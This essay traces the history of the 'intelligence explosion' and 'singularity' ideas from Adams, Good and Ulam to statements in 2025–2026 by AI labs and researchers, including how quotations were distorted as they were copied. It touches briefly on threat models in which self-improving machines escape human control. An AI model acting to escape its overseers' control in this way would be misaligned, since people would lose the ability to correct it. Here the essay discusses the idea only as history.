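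The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby explained how a machine might surpass its designer. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), he treated solving a problem as selecting the right answer from many possibilities. Choosing one out of a million, for example, takes about twenty yes-or-no decisions. A crane lets a person lift more than human muscles could, and Ashby argued that a machine could similarly amplify the power of selection. A person would specify what counts as a solution, and the machine would search for one. Ashby did not argue that each amplifier would design a more powerful one and so set off a runaway process.

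### Henry Adams's dates

The American historian Henry Adams made the fourth claim, with dates, almost fifty years before Ulam's sentence. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, written in 1909, he borrowed the idea of phases from physical chemistry. He believed that human thought changes phase, as water does when it freezes or boils, and that each phase is much shorter than the one before.

Adams dated the mechanical phase from 1600 to 1900 and supposed that the length of each phase, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. The square root of 300 is about 17, so the electric phase would end in 1917. The square root of 17 is about 4, so the next phase, which he called ethereal, would end in 1921, when thought would reach the limit of its possibilities. He allowed that the mechanical phase might last another hundred years. In that case the later phases would take about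 20 and 4½ years, and thought would reach its limit around 2025.

The rule does not work even as arithmetic, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so someone who counted in months would give the electric phase only five years and end it in 1905. The rule also does not produce a final date. Repeated square roots of 300 run 17.3, 4.2, 2.0, 1.4 and on toward 1, so later phases would each last a little over a year and continue without end. Adams got a final date only because he stopped after the ethereal phase.

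Still, Adams made the whole of the fourth claim, that change was accelerating and that there was a point beyond which thought could not go on as before. Acceleration by itself was a common observation. In 1910 the architect Daniel Burnham told a town planning conference in London that the pace of development had "immensely accelerated", but he concluded only that later generations would achieve things that would astonish his own.

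### Lem and Minsky

Two other writers published related ideas at about the same time as Good's 1965 paper. One was the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, who published *Summa Technologiae*, a long non-fiction book about the future of technology, in 1964. Brown (2026) notes in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* that a full English translation did not appear until 2014. Good had finished his first draft in 1963, so he and Lem are unlikely to have influenced each other.

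Lem used the term "intelligence amplifier", as Ashby had. He thought people could use such a machine as a black box, without knowing how it worked, since they already use their own brains that way. He expected people to evolve the machine rather than design it, and like Good he saw promise in Rosenblatt's perceptrons. He also thought greater-than-human intelligence was possible, because evolution had selected for only a few traits and produced "a rather ordinary intelligent being" in man.

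Lem agreed with Good about how people might build the first machine. The passages Brown quotes do not describe a series of machines, each designing the next faster and faster. Lem disagreed with Turing and Butler about what would follow. He dismissed a revolt of the machines as a myth that gives them human motives, and expected dangers that people could not yet imagine.

The American computer scientist Marvin Minsky came much closer to Good's conclusion in an article on artificial intelligence in *Scientific American* in September 1966. He wrote that once people had programs that could genuinely improve themselves, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin", and that the world would not be the same afterward. His prediction includes the second and third claims, with programs in place of machines. Minsky started from the ability to improve, as Good had in 1959, rather than from a machine that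 already surpasses everyone. His article came out a year after Good's best-known paper, so it is at most a parallel, and perhaps not an independent one, since Minsky could have read Good.

### What was new in Good and Ulam

The table shows which of the four claims each text makes, up to 1959.

| Year | Author | Machines surpass people | Machines design better machines | The process speeds itself up | Technology accelerates toward a break |
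|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1863 | Butler | Yes | No, people improve them | No | No |
| 1872 | Butler, in *The Book of the Machines* | Yes | No | No | Fast, but not accelerating |
| 1909 | Adams | No | No | No | Yes, by 1921 or about 2025 |
| 1929 | Wright | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| 1932 | Campbell | Yes | Yes | No, the series ends | No |
| 1935 | Campbell, *The Machine* | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
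| 1948–49 | Von Neumann | No | More complex ones, not cleverer ones | "Explosive", without a mechanism for rising speed | No |
| 1950 | Turing | Not stated | Machines help to program themselves | Only for ideas within a mind | No |
| 1951 | Turing | Yes | No | Hinted at | No |
| 1956 | Ashby | Yes, at solving problems | No series of designers | No | No |
| 1958 | Ulam | No | No | No | Yes |
| 1959 | Good | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

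Good was the first of these writers to argue from the second claim to the third. Wright and Campbell wrote about machines that design machines, but in a story the author decides what the machines achieve, so Campbell could stop his series after a few steps without giving a reason. Von Neumann described a series and used the word "explosive", but nothing in his series becomes a better designer. Turing expected machines to overtake people quickly, but did not say they would do it by designing their successors. Because Good gave an argument, later writers could supply its missing steps and dispute them.

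Ulam's sentence was less original. Adams had already described accelerating change that leads to a break, and Wright had made accelerating technology end in the replacement of the human race. Adams had even borrowed a scientific term, "change of phase", for his break. But a change of phase is an ordinary event, and the same laws describe water before and after it freezes. A singularity suggests a more complete break. Ulam's contribution was to apply that mathematical word to human history, which no earlier author in the table does.

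## How Good and Ulam came to be cited as the origin

People discussed the singularity under that name for about ten years before Vinge traced it back to Ulam and Good. In 1991 Mark Potts, writing as Mark Plus, used the word "Singularitarian" for someone who believed in the concept. Vinge looked for precursors only when preparing his 1993 essay, and nobody seems to have quoted the passages from Ulam and Good together before him.

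A few people had used Good's work before 1993. Good cited it himself, and in 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz repeated Good's sentence about survival with small changes. No similar use of Ulam's sentence from before 1993 is known. Even if the obituary was the first text to express the idea of a singularity, there is little sign that it led anyone to the idea.

### From mailing lists to philosophy

In the 1990s much of the discussion took place among the extropians, who argued on an email list. Members of this mostly American movement hoped that technology would free people from aging and death. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* counts Yudkowsky and Bostrom among them. It also describes the Californian magazines of the time, such as *Wired* and *Mondo 2000*.

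Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000 and at first wanted to bring the singularity about sooner. Within months he began to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent. According to the Canadian magazine Maisonneuve (2010), Kurzweil made the singularity central to his message only after 2000. At one of Kurzweil's talks, Yudkowsky asked whether the singularity would be good or bad and what people could do about it, and Kurzweil had no answer. Yudkowsky later complained on his mailing list, SL4, about what Kurzweil was selling "under the brand name of the 'Singularity'".

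Two works published in 2005 brought Ulam and Good to more readers. Bostrom quoted both in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, and Kurzweil quoted both in *The Singularity Is Near*, which sold to the general public. The essay *Technological Singularity as Idea* reproduces a passage in which Kurzweil moves from the physics of black holes to his own singularity, citing Good and Vinge. Kurzweil's readers therefore met von Neumann, Good and Vinge as forerunners of one idea, although the three meant different things.

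Academic philosophers took up the subject with Chalmers's 2010 paper. *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of scholarly papers, followed in 2012. One of them, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, was apparently the first article to cite Good's 1970 paper for its discussion of ultraintelligent machines. The 1970 paper attracted some attention when it came out, but only because Good let slip a detail of his secret wartime work. So for four decades, people who named Good as a founder overlooked his most detailed account of how a machine might get out of control.

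Writers on the risks of AI then began to recover Good's warnings. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Good's 1959 remark about Utopia or extermination in a timeline of early ideas, and refers readers to Good's later papers, to Vinge and to Yudkowsky. In 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dropping Vinge's word "singularity" from its name but still using Good's term "intelligence explosion". That year it published Yudkowsky's long paper on the returns to cognitive work, which opens with Good's paragraph. The word "singularity" remained associated with Kurzweil, who had helped to found Singularity University in 2009.

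By then Good's argument was known well enough for pollsters to ask about it. In a survey of machine learning researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2017, 29 percent of those who answered thought it likely or quite likely that the intelligence explosion argument was broadly correct. Another 21 percent put the chance at about even, and 50 percent thought it unlikely.

### How Ulam's sentence became von Neumann's

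Vinge introduced the sentence by writing that Ulam "paraphrased John von Neumann as saying" it. The words "as saying" make it easy to read the whole sentence as von Neumann's speech. But Vinge began the quotation with "One conversation centered on", so a careful reader could see that Ulam was describing a conversation. Later copies often omit those four words.

In September 2014, Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity* stated that von Neumann coined the term. It also said that he "spoke of" accelerating progress in the mid-1950s, though Ulam gave no date for the conversation, and it put Ulam's words in quotation marks as if someone had recorded them at the time. *Forbes* printed Ulam's sentence as von Neumann's own and dated it to 1958, when, as Smith points out, von Neumann was already dead. Someone had also cut the sentence's opening, which contained the main verb, and changed "gives"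 to "give" so that technology and the changes in human life became the subject.

Computerwoche's *QuickStudy* keeps Ulam as the source but gives the year of publication as the year of the conversation, which again places the conversation after von Neumann's death. It also cuts the phrase about changes in the way people live, leaving a sentence only about technology.

| Version | Whose words, and when | What changed |
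|---|---|---|
| Ulam, 1958 | Ulam's, about an undated conversation | – |
| Vinge, 1993 | Ulam's paraphrase of von Neumann, 1950s | The introduction, but not the sentence |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Von Neumann's | Kurzweil sums it up as "acceleration and singularity", without "essential" |
| *Technological singularity*, 2014 | Von Neumann's, mid-1950s | The conversation is missing |
| *Forbes*, according to Smith | Von Neumann's, 1958 | The conversation is missing, and "gives" becomes "give" |
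| Computerwoche | Von Neumann's, reported by Ulam from 1958 | The conversation's opening words and the changes in human life are missing |

Other retellings change the meaning. Poundstone (2019), in *The doomsday calculation*, suggests that the singularity in Ulam and von Neumann's sense "could be another name for doomsday". He quotes the end of the sentence as "beyond which human affairs…could not continue". The ellipsis omits "as we know them", which leaves room for human life to go on in some other form. Ulam's sentence may allow Poundstone's reading, but the omitted words are the best evidence against it.

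People have also come to read Ulam's sentence as being about AI. *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity*, a blog post, calls von Neumann the "true origin point" of modern thinking about the singularity. It lists among his insights the idea that intelligence in machines "may evolve far beyond its creators". Ulam's sentence does not contain this idea. Kurzweil probably made this reading easier when he cited the sentence in a foreword to *The Computer and the Brain*, von Neumann's unfinished book comparing the two. Readers who find it there will naturally connect it with thinking machines.

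Writers who quote Ulam's phrase "essential singularity" usually drop the word "essential" when they discuss it. Without that word, "singularity" can just as well mean an infinite value or the center of a black hole. Readers with mathematical training, by contrast, sometimes take the phrase in its exact mathematical sense, which Ulam may not have intended.

Most of these changes make the sentence more useful to someone looking for a founder, because they give it a more famous speaker or a subject closer to AI. The changes need not have been deliberate. A writer who wants a short quotation will cut the opening first, and the next writer, copying the short version, can't tell that the words were Ulam's.

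### What people leave out of Good's paragraph

Good's wording has lasted better because he wrote it himself rather than reporting a conversation, but people end the quotation at different points. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* ends it at "the last invention that man need ever make", with a full stop where Good had a comma. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* does the same, but prints the opening line on survival as a separate quotation. Vinge had kept the docility proviso after that comma in 1993, and Kurzweil dropped it in 2005.

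The full stop makes Good's conditional claim look unconditional. Stopping there also leaves out his closing remark that science fiction, where others had already made the point, is sometimes worth taking seriously. Without that remark, readers will more easily believe that he originated the concept.

*Good 1964*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, prints the passage with these parts and with Good's references to his own earlier work. Its author dislikes the word "docile", which recalls how men once spoke of the danger of educating women. The comparison has some merit if machines can have interests of their own, a possibility Good raised when he asked whether a machine could feel pain. It does not help people decide what to do about a machine that might harm them.

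The programmer Jeff Kaufman, who posts as jefftk, went back to the whole paper in November 2026, the day after attending a protest for AI regulation. jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, writes that he had only seen people cite the paper for that one paragraph. He found that the opening sentence, about survival depending on the machine, "reads very differently now". He took Good to mean that without such a machine people might kill themselves off.

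Paraphrases of Good tend to change how many machines are involved. In his main argument, one machine designs another, which designs a third. But Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* says he wrote that a computer "would rapidly improve itself", and the newsletter article *RSI Is the New AGI* describes the machine as improving "its own design". *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026) combines the two versions, describing a system that designs better machines to improve itself, and dates the concept of recursive self-improvement to Good's 1965 paper.

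The paraphrases have some basis, since Good's fallback was to let a selfish machine improve itself. But the change matters for control because a machine that alters itself has no successor to pass its aim on to, though it might still change that aim by accident while altering the rest of itself.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Schmid correctly describes Good's series of machines, then adds, "The curve goes vertical." Good's explosion did not need a vertical curve, so Schmid's addition combines Good's argument with the idea of a singularity.

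### Historians and critics on the lineage

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular books about robots and AI follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In these, a corrupt world gives way to a perfect one, and people receive purified bodies in which to live there. He had in mind chiefly Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who hoped that people would one day move their minds into machines. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who has written a good deal about Turing, asked a similar question in her chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, which she called *Software Immortals: Science or Faith?*

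This criticism fits Kurzweil well, but it fits Good's paragraph and Ulam's sentence less well because neither mentions immortality or new bodies. But Good wrote of Utopia and extermination in 1959, and he twice called the machine a *deus ex machina*, so not all of the religious language was added later.

The political theorist Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, looks for the background in liberal thought instead. She studied mainly American sources since the 1960s on cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), nanotechnology and superintelligence, and found three different pictures of the future, which she calls Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. She connects them with partly conflicting liberal ideas about what moves history: the unlimited freedom of the individual, the market's ability to organize knowledge, and the adding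 up of everyone's interests over the long term. If Taillandier is right, a line from von Neumann through Good to Kurzweil makes the tradition look more unified than it was and leaves out the postwar arguments about liberalism that shaped it.

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a more hostile case in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). TESCREAL stands for seven movements, including transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism and longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics and help drive the race to build machines with general intelligence.

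Good gives them some support, since he suggested in 1962 that if machines reached a ceiling, "specially bred" men and women might break through it. But his 1965 argument does not use that suggestion. The bundle may also have been looser than its name implies. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, an interview with Torres, Sirius recalls that when he edited the transhumanist magazine *h+*, around 2007 to 2010, people mostly talked about life extension and other enhancements. He says he seldom came across the idea of sacrificing living people for imaginary future ones. Torres says this sounds right, but points out that Bostrom was writing about humanity's potential to become posthuman as early as 2002.

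The two passages may also owe their place to the reputations of the men behind them. Ulam and von Neumann worked on nuclear weapons, and Good broke codes with Turing. Their names add weight to a forecast that might otherwise pass for science fiction. The history of the quotations gives this explanation some support, because the copying errors shifted credit for Ulam's words to von Neumann, who was more famous.

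Good's argument can be judged on its premises, even by readers who don't know he was at Bletchley. Chalmers and Thorstad both examined its steps and came to different conclusions. Ulam's sentence is much harder to judge this way because it has no premises to examine. Without the names, it is one person's impression of where technology was heading. The impression of a very able person can still count for something, but by Ulam's own account von Neumann's forecasts had a mixed record.

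The same reply also applies to Good's critics. His argument does not become false because later believers talked like prophets or because some of them admired eugenics. Geraci, Gebru and Torres can show that people may have believed the conclusion for reasons unrelated to the evidence. That is a good reason to give less weight to how many people believe it, and to check the premises more carefully.

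### The two terms in 2025 and 2026

Vinge predicted in 1993 that the idea of a singularity would loom larger "till the notion becomes a commonplace". By 2026 both the idea and Good's term "intelligence explosion" had become commonplace, though the people who used the words rarely named Good or Ulam.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) used Good's term in the title of their March paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They also describe a "technology explosion", an "industrial explosion" and a century's progress in a decade, which is closer to the explosive science Good imagined in 1962 than to his 1965 argument. In December 2025 the *Guardian* interviewed Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist. According to the article, which the blogger Currier reproduces, letting AI systems train themselves might set off a beneficial "intelligence explosion" or be the moment when people lose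 control.

On 7 May 2026 the term "intelligence explosion" appeared in a research agenda for Anthropic's new institute. Anthropic (2026) asks who should have the power to slow an intelligence explosion, and how to run a "fire drill" for one that would test the decisions of company leaders, boards and governments. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that the phrase had long been confined to AI safety circles. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the reporters that a technology able to generate ideas for improving itself was "a new concept". Good had published the concept in 1959, although it may be new as a product.

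Engineers often prefer a third term. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean a system that can design and develop its own successor without help. Good described the same process, but the essay mentions neither him nor an intelligence explosion. The programmer Willison (2026) noticed that an OpenAI essay used the initials RSI without explaining them, and joked that RSI was the company's "new AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

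Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, likes the word "singularity". In June 2025 he published an essay called *The Gentle Singularity*, and in a podcast released on 25 July 2026 he said, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained the singularity as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself. This definition applies Vinge's term to Good's mechanism and doesn't mention whether anyone can foresee what comes next.

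On 28 September 2026, researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist published a warning about an intelligence explosion. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that they imagined a year's advances happening within weeks, but considered the explosion far from certain. Shortages of computing power, slow training runs or diminishing returns might prevent it. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, counts 22 authors and says they define the term as years of progress happening in months. This definition compares speeds, as Good's 1962 definition of "explosive" did.

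Less than three weeks later, on 17 October, Clark lectured to economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. "The singularity is here," he told them. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) credits the forecast to Vinge's 1993 essay. He quotes its lines about intelligent minds creating still more intelligent ones on a shorter time scale, which are the part of the essay closest to Good's idea.

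Clark had put his name to a paper that called an intelligence explosion uncertain, and then announced that the singularity had begun. These positions were consistent, because by "singularity" he meant only that AI would speed up science and technology so much that people would struggle to keep up. That is a weaker claim than an intelligence explosion, though a singularity in the mathematical sense would be a stronger one. A listener who knows only the mathematical meaning, or only Vinge's, would think he was claiming far more than he was.
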